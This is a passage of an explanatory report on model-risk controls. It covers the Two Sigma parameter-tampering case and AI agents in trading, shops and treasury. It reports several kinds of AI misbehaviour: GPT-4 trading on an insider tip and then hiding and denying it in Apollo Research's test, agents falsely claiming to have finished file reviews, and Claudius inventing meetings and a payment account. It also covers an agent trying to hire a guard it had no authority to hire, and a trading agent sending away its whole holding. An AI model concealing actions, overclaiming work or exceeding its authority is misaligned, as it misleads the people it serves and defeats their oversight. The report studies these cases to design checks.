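Two Sigma required new models to produce forecasts that complemented those of its existing models. A duplicate model adds little information, and if the firm mistakes its forecast for an independent one, it will invest too much in the same idea. According to Stempel, who reported on the charges for Reuters in September 2025, Two Sigma increased its use of Wu's models because it believed they were different enough from its existing ones.

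In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York describes a criminal indictment that accuses Wu of two kinds of deception. Prosecutors allege that he changed parameters after the firm had approved and released his models, and that he secretly tested models on data sets that misrepresented how they would perform after release. If both allegations are true, the approval process failed twice, because the firm approved models on misleading evidence and then ran them with parameters it had not approved.

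In 2023 employees noticed that the forecasts of Wu's models correlated more closely with those of other models than expected, and Two Sigma began investigating. By then, according to the SEC's dates, the changes had been going on for more than a year.

Anyone with access to the forecasts could in principle have found this much sooner. If two models each forecast 1,000 shares and their forecasts are unrelated, chance alone will usually keep the measured correlation between −0.06 and 0.06. A correlation of 0.5 would therefore stand out on the first day. Daily profits are far less informative. With 20 days of profits from two unrelated models, chance can easily produce a correlation anywhere between −0.44 and 0.44, so a manager who looked only at profits might need months to be sure. (In practice the range for forecasts is wider than 0.06, because shares in the same industry tend to move together.)

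Two good models should also agree to some extent, because both are predicting the same prices. A sensible alarm would therefore go off when their correlation rises above the level the firm measured at approval. In the example, B's correlation with A would jump from about zero to nearly one on the day of the edit, long before B's share of the money had grown.

According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Wu made further unauthorised changes to hide the earlier ones after the firm uncovered the scheme. If so, he could still edit the evidence while under suspicion. A firm that suspects tampering should copy the current parameters and close access before asking questions, even if this interrupts innocent employees' research. Two Sigma suspended Wu in August 2023, as Our Town Downtown's *Feds Seek to Seize UES Condo from Chinese Whiz after Indictment* reports, and fired him in 2024.

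### A net gain and $165 million of harm

Two Sigma found that the changes had produced unintended gains of about $450 million for some funds, including funds in which its employees invest, and losses of about $170 million for other clients. The SEC puts the harm at no less than $165 million, the amount Two Sigma voluntarily repaid to the affected funds and accounts.

By the firm's figures, its clients as a group gained about $280 million from the changes. A report that showed only this total would have given directors no reason to worry. They might not even have noticed the gain, because it was less than 0.5% of the more than $60 billion that Two Sigma manages.

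The total is misleading because the money belongs to different people. An investment adviser owes a duty to each client, so it can't offset a pension fund's losses with the gains of a fund for its own staff. Two Sigma therefore had to pay the $165 million itself, plus the $90 million in penalties. The SEC divided the penalties equally between the firm's two advisory companies, Two Sigma Investments and Two Sigma Advisers, for breaching their duties to clients and for related compliance and supervision failures.

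Even a separate profit figure for each client may not reveal the harm. A fund that earned 4% when the approved models would have earned 5% has lost money through the changes, but its accounts show a gain. To find the loss, the firm has to calculate what the approved models would have earned on the same days and compare that with the actual return, which it can only do if it kept the approved parameters.

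The gain is also weak evidence of whether the changes were safe. The edited portfolio in the example has a higher expected profit than the approved one, so in most years the edit would appear to have helped. But its return for each unit of risk is lower (0.60 against 0.63), and a bad year would be worse. Managers who saw only the profits would probably give B more money. The extra profit would need investigating, as Zillow's did in 2021.

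### Pay for models that seemed original

The authorities allege that Wu's motive was his pay. Investment Executive's *Quant developer allegedly duped firm* reports that he allegedly aimed to create a false impression that his models generated "unique alpha". Alpha is the return an investor earns beyond what the market or other known factors explain, and a firm with many models will pay most for alpha it doesn't already have.

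In a December 2023 court petition, Wu gave his pay as $4.2 million in 2020, $2.8 million in 2021 and about $23.5 million in 2022. He cited the figures to show how much the firm's statements about him had damaged his career. The 2022 increase is consistent with the alleged motive but does not prove it, since such a firm might also pay that much for good models that nobody had altered.

If the firm in the example pays B's author 10% of B's profit, the author has an incentive to make the edit. The approved version earns the author £50,000 a year, which is 10% of a 2% return on £25 million. After the edit, B appears to make 6% on £50 million, and the bonus rises to £300,000. Yet B now contributes almost nothing of its own, because the firm would make practically the same trades if it switched B off and gave all the money to A.

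A better formula would base the bonus on how much the model improves the whole portfolio. This is hard to calculate because the firm would have to put a monetary value on the reduction in risk, and the modeler could reasonably dispute that value. In its approved form, B lowers expected profit from the £6 million that A would earn alone to £5 million, and is useful only because it lowers risk by more. Whichever formula it chooses, the firm should calculate the bonus from forecasts and parameters that the modeler can't edit. Otherwise the modeler can inflate the figures, as JPMorgan's traders did with their marks.

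The form of the pay also affected how much Two Sigma could recover. According to Stempel, the firm cancelled $8 million of Wu's performance grants for 2021 and 2022, 31% of the total, but had not recouped $17.8 million of cash bonuses for the same years. If the firm had held back a larger share for three years, it could have cancelled more without going to court. But deferred pay makes it harder to hire people whom competitors will pay in cash, and it doesn't deter people who expect never to be caught.

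### Wu's answer, and the state of the cases

Wu denied responsibility for the losses. In the 2023 petition seeking the names of employees who had talked about him to investors and journalists, he blamed "abysmally weak controls" and reckless investment decisions. He also said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval.

The SEC's case against Two Sigma supports Wu's account of the firm's controls. The SEC found that the firm failed to act for years and failed to supervise the employee who made the changes. Wu's claim that the practice was common matters more to his defence, because it bears on whether he deceived anyone. If many modelers edited live parameters and their managers knew, it would be harder to call his edits fraud. That would also be worse for Two Sigma's clients, because the firm would have to check every model with parameters in the database, not only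 the 14 that the SEC attributes to Wu.

However, common practice would not explain everything in the charges. A modeler who openly adjusts a parameter has no need to test the model on misleading data or make more edits after an investigation begins. Those two allegations are the most damaging if prosecutors can prove them. The January 2025 order does not prove them, because it was a settlement between the SEC and Two Sigma, and the firm had an interest in an account that put most of the blame on one employee.

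On 11 September 2025 prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment charging Wu with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The same day, the SEC sued him for repayment of the alleged gains, a civil penalty and a ban from working with investment advisers. The U.S. Attorney's Office described him as a fugitive. Public reports up to early December 2026 mention no arrest, plea or ruling in either case. The criminal case may stall for a long time, because American federal courts do not normally begin a trial without the defendant.

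### Controlling parameters as strictly as code

At firms that write software, change control usually means that a programmer proposes a change, somebody else reviews it, and a log records who released it and when. Two Sigma's weakness was that it had similar controls for code but did not apply them to all the numbers the code used. Under the European test, even a different alert threshold can be a material change, so a new value of k would clearly need testing and approval.

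The simplest remedy is to approve the code and its parameters together and let only an independent release team change either. This works for a number like k, which should rarely change, but not for a parameter that the firm has to update every morning, such as an estimate of a share's volatility. For those parameters, the firm can approve the method of calculation and a permitted range, and automatically reject any value outside the range. Too wide a range would let harmful changes through. If the firm allowed k to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the damaging edit in the example would pass.

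A firm that can't close its database at once could still run a program each night that compares every live parameter with the approved copy and sends any differences to someone outside the research team. At Two Sigma this might have exposed the first alleged edit within a day. The comparison is inexpensive, but it will produce many harmless alerts if modelers often change parameters for good reasons. Staff would then soon learn to ignore the alerts, as Citigroup's traders did with their pop-up warnings, unless the firm first required modelers to register each legitimate change.

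Neither the lock nor the nightly comparison would have caught a model that was misleading from the start. If its author chose test data that made it look original, the approved copy would already contain the problem, and the live version would match it. Validators therefore have to choose the test data themselves and keep some of it from the author until the model is finished. They should then compare the model's first weeks of live forecasts with its test forecasts before the firm allocates much money to it.

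## AI agents that trade or spend, and what they report to their principals

Two Sigma's staff had to work out from forecasts and parameters what somebody had changed in a model. An AI agent built on a large language model can tell its principal, the person or firm it acts for, what it has done and why. But the model writes this report the same way it writes any other text, so the report may not match what happened.

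To check an agent's report, the principal needs a record that the agent did not write, such as a bank statement or a log in which ordinary software stores every order the agent sends and every file it opens. If the report and the record disagree, the cause may be error, invention or concealment. In an error, the agent acts on a mistaken belief and may repeat the mistake in its report. An invention is a statement for which the agent has no source. Concealment means leaving out or denying something that the agent's own records contain. A principal who has only the report usually can't tell which of these has happened, or whether anything is wrong.

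### GPT-4 and an illegal tip

At Britain's AI summit in November 2023, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, demonstrated OpenAI's GPT-4 trading on inside information and hiding this from its user (Fortune, 2023). The researchers, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn, had the model manage a share portfolio for an invented firm under the name Alpha. They wrote the emails it received and simulated the market.

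Alpha learned from one email that the firm was struggling and needed to make money, and got advance knowledge of a merger from another. It could consult an analysis tool, send a message or trade. If it traded, it had to tell its manager, Amy, what information it had used.

The researchers ran the scenario 300 times. According to *GPT-4 Wouldn’t Lie to Me . . . Would It?*, a summary of their work, GPT-4 bought the tipped shares about 75% of the time. In about 78% of those trades, it did not disclose that the tip had played a part. When the researchers then asked whether it had known about the merger beforehand, it denied this about 88% of the time. Multiplying the three rates suggests that about half of all runs ended with an illegal trade, a misleading report and a denial.

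Alpha's action was the purchase, its own account was the message to Amy, and the independent record was the inbox containing the tip. The researchers could easily find the discrepancy because they had planted the tip. They could also read the reasoning GPT-4 wrote before it acted, which in some runs included a plan to leave the tip out: "I must mention only the public market data in my message". Concealment explains these runs better than error does. A real manager would have seen only the message, and a compliance officer would have needed a reason to search the emails.

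The researchers also changed the instructions and the pressure on the model. The last column below multiplies the two rates before it.

| Version of the scenario | Bought the tipped shares | Hid the tip, among those trades | Bought and hid, among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75% | 78% | 59% |
| Instructions discouraged illegal trades | 8% | 95% | 8% |
| No email about poor results | 10% | 61% | 6% |
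| No email and no examples of failed trades | 0% | – | 0% |

Discouraging GPT-4 from making illegal trades prevented most of them, but the model disclosed the insider tip in only about 5% of the rest, compared with 22% in the standard version. A firm that forbids something should therefore expect fewer breaches but should not rely on the agent to report them. Removing the pressure to perform worked about as well as the prohibition, which suggests that an instruction such as "we need a good quarter" deserves the same review as a trading limit.

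The experiment covered a single invented situation, and people disagree about what it reveals. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on AI systems as insider threats, lists it as an example but notes that the behaviour doesn't require a human-like intention to deceive. Shkolnikov (2026) goes further in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, arguing that the researchers supplied the role and the objective and sampled the model's words partly at random, so a false answer may not have been the most probable one. These are good objections to calling GPT-4 a schemer, but they matter less to a deploying organisation, whose manager would have received a false report either way.

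Shkolnikov also rebuilt the scenario with two newer models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download, so he could measure how strongly each favoured an answer before giving it. He asked them whether non-public information had reached Alpha before the announcement. When Amy did not already know about the tip, and so could be misled by a false answer, the preference for hiding it was 33 percentage points stronger in Gemma and 13 points stronger in Qwen than when she did.

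But the effect depended heavily on how Shkolnikov worded the question. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when he framed the question positively, but only 8 and 1 when he framed it negatively. His follow-up test of how to word the manager's knowledge was inconclusive, so his results don't establish that a firm should tell its agent that the manager has already seen the log. They also don't show whether newer models would make the illegal trade less often than GPT-4 did, and neither model he tested is among the strongest that companies sell.

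### What current agents claim to have done

The evidence on the leading models of 2026 is better, although it comes from office work rather than trading. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files, for example to find security faults in a billing service or decide whether a payments service was ready for release. The agents had working tools and enough capacity to read everything, and they were not told to hide anything. The prompt asked them to explain how they had decided what to review.

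The researchers compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, or more than half of all runs, the report was misleading because the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files.

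The models misled in different ways. Claude Opus 5 left 61 of its 100 reviews incomplete. It admitted this in 25 and falsely claimed a complete review in the other 36. Grok 4.6 left 82 incomplete. It falsely claimed a complete review in only 8, but in 54 it did not mention that the review was incomplete. A firm that tested only for false statements would have preferred Grok, even though Grok's reports were misleading more often.

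Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed the faults the researchers had planted about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. If a finance team asks an agent to check 60 invoices before a payment run and it opens only 45, a fraudulent invoice may be among the 15 it skipped.

Smyth and colleagues deliberately avoided judging intent. A claim to have read a file the agent never opened is an invention in the sense used above, but a report that doesn't mention a gap could be concealing it or could just be incomplete. Their measure of which files an agent read is also more reliable than their classification of its claims, because they used another AI model to assess the wording of the reports. Still, a firm that keeps logs can easily make the same comparison by automatically listing the files an agent opened beside its report.

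Agents also misreport their actions outside the laboratory. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies users' accounts of agent failures and finds that 10.3% involved an agent misrepresenting its own actions. One user discovered that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so. Because these complaints come only from people who noticed a failure, we can infer little from the figure about how often agents misreport their actions or how many cases go unnoticed.

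### Claudius, a shopkeeper with real customers

In early 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with some baskets and an iPad for payment, and the agent was nicknamed Claudius. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

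According to Anthropic, Claudius decided what to stock, when to reorder and what to charge. It could search the web, change prices at the checkout, keep notes and talk to customers on Slack. It could also email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler, a role not disclosed to Claudius.

The shop lost money. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube, others did too. Claudius quoted prices without research and sold cubes for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Customers talked it into discounts and free items. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up nearly all its customers. When one of them questioned this, it announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. It also passed up a customer's offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online.

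These were mostly errors of judgement, and they were easy to see in the shop's balance. Anthropic also needed the Slack messages to understand them, because the accounts could show that Claudius had sold a cube too cheaply, but not that a customer had talked it into a discount.

Claudius's inventions were harder to deal with. For a time it told customers to pay into an invented account on Venmo, a payment app. The shop's real account provided an independent record to check this instruction against. Anthropic does not say who noticed the error. In an ordinary company, staff could catch it before a customer pays by comparing every account number an agent sends out with an approved list. Reconciling sales with receipts would also reveal it, but only after money had gone missing.

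On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, though no such person worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to look for another supplier and said it had signed the contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon. The next morning it promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

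Claudius then wrote in its notes that it had met the security staff and been told that the episode was an April Fool's joke, but no such meeting took place. This is the most worrying part of the episode for an auditor, because a dated note of a meeting looks like evidence, and an agent may treat its notes as fact days later, when it no longer has the original conversation. An agent's notes are part of its own account, so they cannot serve as the independent record.

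### A second agent as manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius, the agent running the shop, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, browse suppliers' websites, track customers and orders, and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also made it look up prices and delivery times before answering a request. It still could not pay suppliers, so a person had to check every purchase. The shop expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

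Anthropic considered the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. Another change, adding a second agent named Seymour Cash to act as chief executive, was much less successful. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Seymour tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up the whole price of an item rather than part of it. It approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. A monthly report that tracked only discounts would have shown a great improvement and omitted the money lost through refunds and store credits.

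Seymour's own reports also needed checking. In one message to Claudius, Seymour gave a revenue target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20 and a gap of $12,287.25. The correct gap is $12,350.80. The $63.55 error is trivial, but it shows that an agent's report can contain a mistake in simple subtraction. A firm should have ordinary software calculate such totals from the ledger and leave the agent to comment on them.

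Anthropic suggested that the shop may have become profitable in spite of the AI agent acting as its chief executive, and noted that both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. Giving one agent the title of manager does not create a second line of defence against the other's mistakes. Two people trained by the same company can also make the same mistake, but they are less likely to both make it every time.

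In the clearest example, an engineer proposed agreeing in advance on a price for onions to be bought in January. Seymour welcomed the idea and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 each, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere, and the two sides would settle any difference from the agreed price. If onions had risen to $1.30, the shop would have owed $260 even though it had never stocked any. This exposure would not have appeared in the shop's stock list or bank balance.

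Another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and Seymour cancelled the plan. A colleague also stopped Claudius from hiring a security guard, which it had no authority to do, at $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage. In both cases, a person happened to read the conversation in time. Anthropic's staff were unusually attentive because many were trying to make the agents fail, and an ordinary company could not count on that level of attention.

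### Andon Market and the cap of $100,000

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a full shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. Andon Labs' Lukas Petersson told NBC News that Luna had "full financial autonomy" with a cap of about $100,000. But his team opened Luna's bank accounts and still approves significant purchases, so Luna's autonomy is only partial. The cap is a firm limit if the bank refuses payments above it, but if it is written only in Luna's instructions, it depends on Luna following them.

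When a reporter telephoned before the shop opened, Luna, the AI running it, said it had ordered tea from a particular supplier and explained why the tea suited the shop. The shop does not sell tea. Luna corrected the claim a few minutes after the call, in an email that Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* quotes: "We do not sell tea. I don't know why I said that." The supplier's name and the explanation had made the claim sound more credible, but an order book would have disproved it at once. Andon Labs found the voice system much less reliable than the text system and switched to written messages, which also leave a record.

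Logs can also correct accounts that exaggerate what an agent did alone. Luna later dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that, according to the conversation logs, Luna had written the attendance policy, forgotten it and needed a reminder to look it up. Without the logs, Luna would appear to have applied its own rules consistently.

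Andon Labs' shops and cafés now use several agents each. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that directs others responsible for purchasing, customers and deliveries. The lead agent may then base its reports to people on what the other agents report to it. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subordinate agents without verifying them. If a purchasing agent invented an order, the lead agent could therefore report it to its principal as fact.

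### Lobstar Wilde gives away its holding

Claudius's mistakes cost little because the shop was small and people handled its purchases. Neither was true of Lobstar Wilde, a trading agent that Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, started on 20 February 2026 as a personal experiment. He gave it a wallet with $50,000 of the cryptocurrency Solana and an account on X, and told it to turn the money into $1 million. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, strangers soon created a token named after the agent and sent it 5% of the supply. Lobstar Wilde began giving small amounts of this token to people who asked for help.

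On 22 February a user asked for 4 SOL, Solana's currency, to treat his uncle's tetanus. The agent meant to send a small tip but sent its entire holding of the token. It announced the mistake itself in a post that ForkLog reproduces, saying it had tried to send four dollars and had given away "a quarter million dollars". The published figures differ because they come from different sources.

| Figure | Amount | Source |
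|---|---|---|
| Intended tip | $4 | The agent's post |
| Intended tip | $300–320 | SolanaFloor, from the request and earlier tips |
| Tokens sent | About 53 million | Transfer on the public blockchain |
| Value when sent | About $250,000 | The agent's post |
| Value when sent | About $441,000 | SolanaFloor, at the price then quoted |
| Recipient's proceeds | About $40,000 | SolanaFloor, from reports of his sale |

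The number of tokens is the most reliable figure, since anyone can look up the transfer. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) also gives the $441,000 valuation, which is based on the market price, but its summary is machine-written and adds little independent support. The recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes for only 9% of that amount, probably because few people were ready to buy so many tokens at once. Neither figure shows how much a slower sale could have raised.

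The intended amount is less certain, because the blockchain doesn't record what the agent meant to send. The agent may have confused 4 SOL with four dollars when it gave the figure as $4. It admitted its error promptly and showed no sign of concealing it, but it probably misstated the size of the tip.

According to Pash's explanation of the error, the agent's session had crashed because the name of one of its tools was too long. When he restarted it, the agent still had its long-term notes but had lost the recent conversation, including the information that it already held a large number of tokens. It bought a few more for the tip, checked the wallet, saw about 52 million, mistook them all for the new purchase and sent them.

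Pash's account is plausible and fits the transfer, but he built the agent and was explaining his own oversight. His account also contradicts the OECD entry, which gives the simpler explanation that the agent misread the request. An outsider would need the session log to tell which is right, because the blockchain records what left the wallet but not the information the agent was acting on.

On Pash's account, subtracting the balance before the purchase from the balance after it would have prevented the loss. At the price used for the $441,000 valuation, a tip of about $310 would have been about 37,000 tokens, so the transfer was more than 1,400 times too large. But the agent no longer had the earlier balance in memory, so the wallet software would have had to store it and make the comparison.

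### Limits outside the model

A limit on each transfer would have worked regardless of what the agent believed. Such limits are rare in published research on trading agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 15 academic designs based on language models and found none with rule-based position limits. Seven of the designs have released code, none of which enforces a position limit or a stop-loss (an automatic sale after a set loss) outside the language model.

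The designs are prototypes, and a firm that adopts one can add its own limits. It has to write some of the software itself, since none of the seven releases can send an order to a broker. However, the firm could mistake a "risk manager" agent inside the design for a limit. That agent can advise against a trade, but it works by exchanging text with the other agents, and a false headline or a forgotten balance may mislead it too.

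Companies that sell agent trading to private investors offer some outside controls. The personal finance site Finder compared the terms of five platforms in an article carried by Boston 25 News. Coinbase lets customers put an agent in a separate account and limit its capital, the assets it may trade and the size of each trade. Robinhood also requires a separately funded account and notifies the customer of every trade. Its support staff can compare the customer's instruction with what the agent did, the comparison a principal most needs after a dispute. All five platforms place the risk of bad trades on the customer, so a small company using such an account would have to set the limits and read the notifications itself.

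Finder points out that these controls would not have stopped Lobstar Wilde, which was not a customer of any of the platforms. But Pash could have built the same kind of limit into the wallet. A $1,000 limit per transfer would have blocked the gift and still allowed a $310 tip, provided the agent could not change the limit or send the tokens another way. He would also have needed a daily limit, because an agent with no memory of its earlier tips could give away $441,000 in about 1,400 transfers of the intended size.

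## Corporate and bank treasuries: AI that places cash and hedges risk

Lobstar Wilde kept all its money in one wallet, whereas a large company has dozens of bank accounts, often in several countries. Its treasurer has to make sure each account holds enough money when payments fall due. AI can forecast those payments, or it can send the money itself, which requires giving it much more authority.

### What a treasurer decides

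Most treasury work starts with a cash forecast, an estimate of what customers will pay in and what the company must pay out over the coming days and months. If the forecast shows a surplus, the treasurer decides which banks or funds should hold it and for how long. If it shows a shortfall, the treasurer chooses how to borrow and whether to fix the interest rate.

The treasurer also hedges, which means taking a position to offset a risk the company already has. Suppose an American company expects €50 million from customers in six months. That is worth $55 million at $1.10 to the euro but only $50 million at $1.00. The company can avoid the uncertainty by agreeing today to sell the euros at a fixed rate. A company with a $200 million variable-rate loan pays another $2 million a year for each percentage point that rates rise. It can use a swap to exchange the variable rate for a fixed one.

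A bank's treasury also invests deposits that the bank has not lent out, as JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office did, and keeps enough money at the central bank to settle payments during the day.

A board can't make these decisions every morning, so it delegates them through a treasury policy. The policy usually lists the banks and contracts the treasurer may use, the limits on each, how much of a forecast exposure to hedge, and who may approve what. A dealer might be allowed to place $20 million for a month and the treasurer $50 million for three months, with anything larger going to the finance director. The policy should also specify what software may do, because a program that places deposits under the dealer's login has the dealer's $20 million authority, even if the board never considered giving it any.

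Software that only forecasts can still lead a company into a bad trade, even when a person approves it. Suppose the policy requires the treasurer to hedge 80% of forecast euro receipts. A model forecasts €50 million, so the treasurer approves a contract to sell €40 million in advance at $1.10, but only €30 million arrives. The company must deliver €10 million it doesn't have. If the euro has risen to $1.20, buying the missing euros costs $1 million more than the company receives for them.

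### One limit for the whole group

A hypothetical company has $400 million in cash and a policy limit of $100 million at any one bank. An AI system proposes placing $130 million at a bank that pays 0.3 percentage points more than the others. The deposit would earn an extra $390,000 a year, but an automatic check blocks it. The company could still place $100 million there and earn an extra $300,000, so obeying the limit costs it $90,000 a year.

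Two of the company's subsidiaries notice the same attractive rate at the bank, where the company has not yet placed any cash. One deposits $80 million and the other $70 million.

| What the check counts | Deposits at the bank | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First subsidiary only | $80 million | $100 million | Passes |
| Second subsidiary only | $70 million | $100 million | Passes |
| The whole group | $150 million | $100 million | $50 million over |

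The group now has $20 million more at the bank than the AI system planned to place there. Yet each subsidiary's books match its bank statement, and neither subsidiary is over the limit as its own staff would calculate it. If the bank fails and depositors eventually recover 60% of their money, the group will lose $60 million, compared with $40 million if it had kept to the limit.

The breach shows up only if the check adds together the deposits of every company in the group. The check also has to reserve room for each deposit when it is approved. If both subsidiaries apply at 10 a.m. and the software compares each request with last night's balances, $100 million will appear to be free both times. If the software reserves the first $80 million, only $20 million is left for the second subsidiary. The total should also include other money the bank owes the group. For example, a $15 million gain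 on currency contracts with the same bank would raise the exposure from $150 million to $165 million.

A group without shared, up-to-date records could instead give each subsidiary a limit of $50 million. This keeps the total within $100 million, but one subsidiary may have more cash to place than its limit allows while the other leaves part of its limit unused. A group-wide limit matters even more if every subsidiary uses the same AI system, because the copies are likely to pick the same bank.

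### What treasuries use AI for

Treasurers are interested in AI, but most had made little use of it by early 2026. The research firm Coalition Greenwich surveyed more than 100 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Bloomberg Law's *Corporate Treasuries Are Slow to Adopt AI, Survey Finds* (2026), fewer than 10% of treasury teams used AI for core functions such as forecasting and fraud detection, and half had not started using it.

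An article in *flow*, a Deutsche Bank publication, is more optimistic about what appears to be the same survey. More than half of treasury departments either used AI to reconcile accounts or planned to within 12 months, and nearly half had improved their cash forecasts with AI or planned to. The two readings are compatible because the larger figures include plans. Bottomline describes AI as common in cash forecasting, but it sells treasury software and so has an interest in that conclusion.

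Treasurers' associations report a similar gap between interest and use. Georgia CEO's *Over 75% of US Firms Experienced Payments Fraud in 2025* (2026) describes a survey by the Association for Financial Professionals (AFP) in which 76% of American organisations had experienced attempted or actual payments fraud in 2025, but only 17% used AI against it. NeuGroup's *AI Moves Up Treasury’s 2026 Priority List* (2026) ranks AI second among treasurers' priorities for the year, behind cash-flow forecasting. Treasurers also told the AFP that forecasting cash flow was one of their hardest tasks. These surveys measure adoption and plans, so they can't show whether AI has yet cost a treasury money.

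Most of these uses produce information, such as a forecast or a fraud alert. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) distinguishes this from issuing a payment instruction, which changes what a firm owns or owes. Aldasoro and Desai (2025), in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, divide the use of AI in payments into five levels.

| Level | Example | Who moves the money |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Sends alerts and reports balances | A person, who makes every decision |
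| Assistant | Recommends a transfer | A person, who may accept the advice |
| Operator | Sends non-urgent payments under fixed rules | Software |
| Actor | Changes payment priorities as conditions change | Software, within limits set by a person |
| Agent | Manages payments and cash from start to finish | Software, with little supervision |

The most important step for a treasury policy is the move from assistant to operator, because the software then needs its own authority to act. That step doesn't require AI. Aldasoro and Desai point out that simple programs already send small, non-urgent payments under fixed rules.

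Some AI agents also spend small amounts on data, computing and other agents' services. They usually pay from a wallet funded by their owner, sometimes with spending limits, according to *AgentBank* (2026). A company that gives 200 agents $5,000 each has $1 million in wallets that may not appear on the treasurer's list of accounts. *AgentBank* proposes that agents share a pooled reserve instead. This would leave less cash idle, but the smaller reserve might run short if all the agents spent at once. The treasurer would also have to treat the pool as another counterparty with its own limit.

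### An AI cash manager with $10

In a paper published through the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, Aldasoro and Desai tested whether a general-purpose AI model could decide when a bank should send its payments. Large banks pay each other through systems that settle each payment immediately and in full, using money at the central bank. A bank that sets aside too little money has to delay payments, while one that sets aside too much pays for money it doesn't need. The bank can also use incoming payments to fund its own, but it can't be sure when they will arrive.

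The researchers used OpenAI's o3 model through ChatGPT, without giving it any special training. They described a situation in a few sentences, asked what the model would do, and repeated each question ten times in fresh sessions.

| Situation | Usual answer | Runs with that answer |
|---|---|---|
| $10 available, two $1 payments waiting, and a possible urgent $10 payment next | Delay both small payments | 10 of 10 |
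| $10 available, payments of $1 and $2 waiting, a 90% chance of receiving $2, and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next | Send only the $1 payment | 9 of 10 |
| Choose how much money to set aside before two rounds of payments, with a 99% chance of receiving $5 in each | Set aside $5 | 8 of 10 |

The last column measures consistency, and a consistent answer can still be wrong. In the first situation, the model delayed both small payments in all ten runs, even when the chance of an urgent payment was only 0.5%. It accepted a certain delay of $2 to avoid a 0.5% chance of delaying $10, which makes sense only if an urgent dollar costs at least 40 times as much to delay as an ordinary one. The question gave no costs, so the model had to assume how cautious the bank wanted to be. A treasury policy would have to state how much more it costs to delay an urgent payment.

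The researchers acknowledge that the model's usual answer to the second question, to send the $1 payment and delay the $2 one, was not fully optimal. Sending $1 leaves the bank with $9, or $11 once the expected $2 arrives. Sending $2 instead leaves $8, or $10 after the receipt, which still covers the urgent $10 payment. Either way, the bank falls short only if the expected $2 doesn't arrive, so delaying the larger payment made a shortfall no less likely. The model also proposed waiting for the incoming $2 before sending the $2 payment, but sending it then would leave only $9 for the urgent $10 payment.

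In the third situation, the bank had to send $5 in the first round and had a 90% chance of an urgent $10 payment in the second. Setting aside $5 was a good choice, but the model's explanation seriously underestimated the risk of having to borrow. It put the probability at 0.00045 by counting only the case in which both expected receipts failed to arrive. One missing receipt is enough to leave the bank short, so the probability is 0.9 × (1 − 0.99²), or about 1.8%, which is about 40 times the model's figure. The decision was still right, because setting aside another $5 would have cost 7.5 cents to avoid an expected loss of less than one cent. But a treasurer who approved it based on that explanation would have badly misjudged the risk. Ordinary software should calculate such probabilities, just as it should have calculated Seymour Cash's revenue gap.

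The researchers also had GPT-5's agent mode complete a multiple-choice web form without help. Some questions described several transfers of $50 million from a client who normally sent between $1 million and $5 million. The agent tended to choose human review, as a bank would want, but it was only answering questions on a form, and neither model moved any money.

The paper's evidence supports a narrower claim than its conclusion that general-purpose models could automate routine cash management. The experiments did not compare the models with human cash managers, left out the rules of real payment systems and tested only one bank at a time. The paper warns that many banks with similar AI systems might all react the same way in a crisis. If every bank delays its payments to save cash, each receives less and has more reason to delay. The abstract of the later version, Aldasoro and Desai's *AI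 agents for cash management in payment systems* in the *Journal of Financial Market Infrastructures*, describes the scenarios as "stylized" and asks whether AI can "assist with" the work, which fits the results better. Newer models may do better on these questions than o3, which was already being replaced when the paper appeared.

### IndusInd Bank's trades with itself

The best-documented recent failure of treasury reporting involved no AI. IndusInd Bank, India's fifth-largest private-sector bank, had for years reported profits on trades between its own desks. On 10 March 2025 it disclosed discrepancies in its accounting for derivatives (*Disclosure under Regulation 30*, 2025), and its shares fell 27% the next day.

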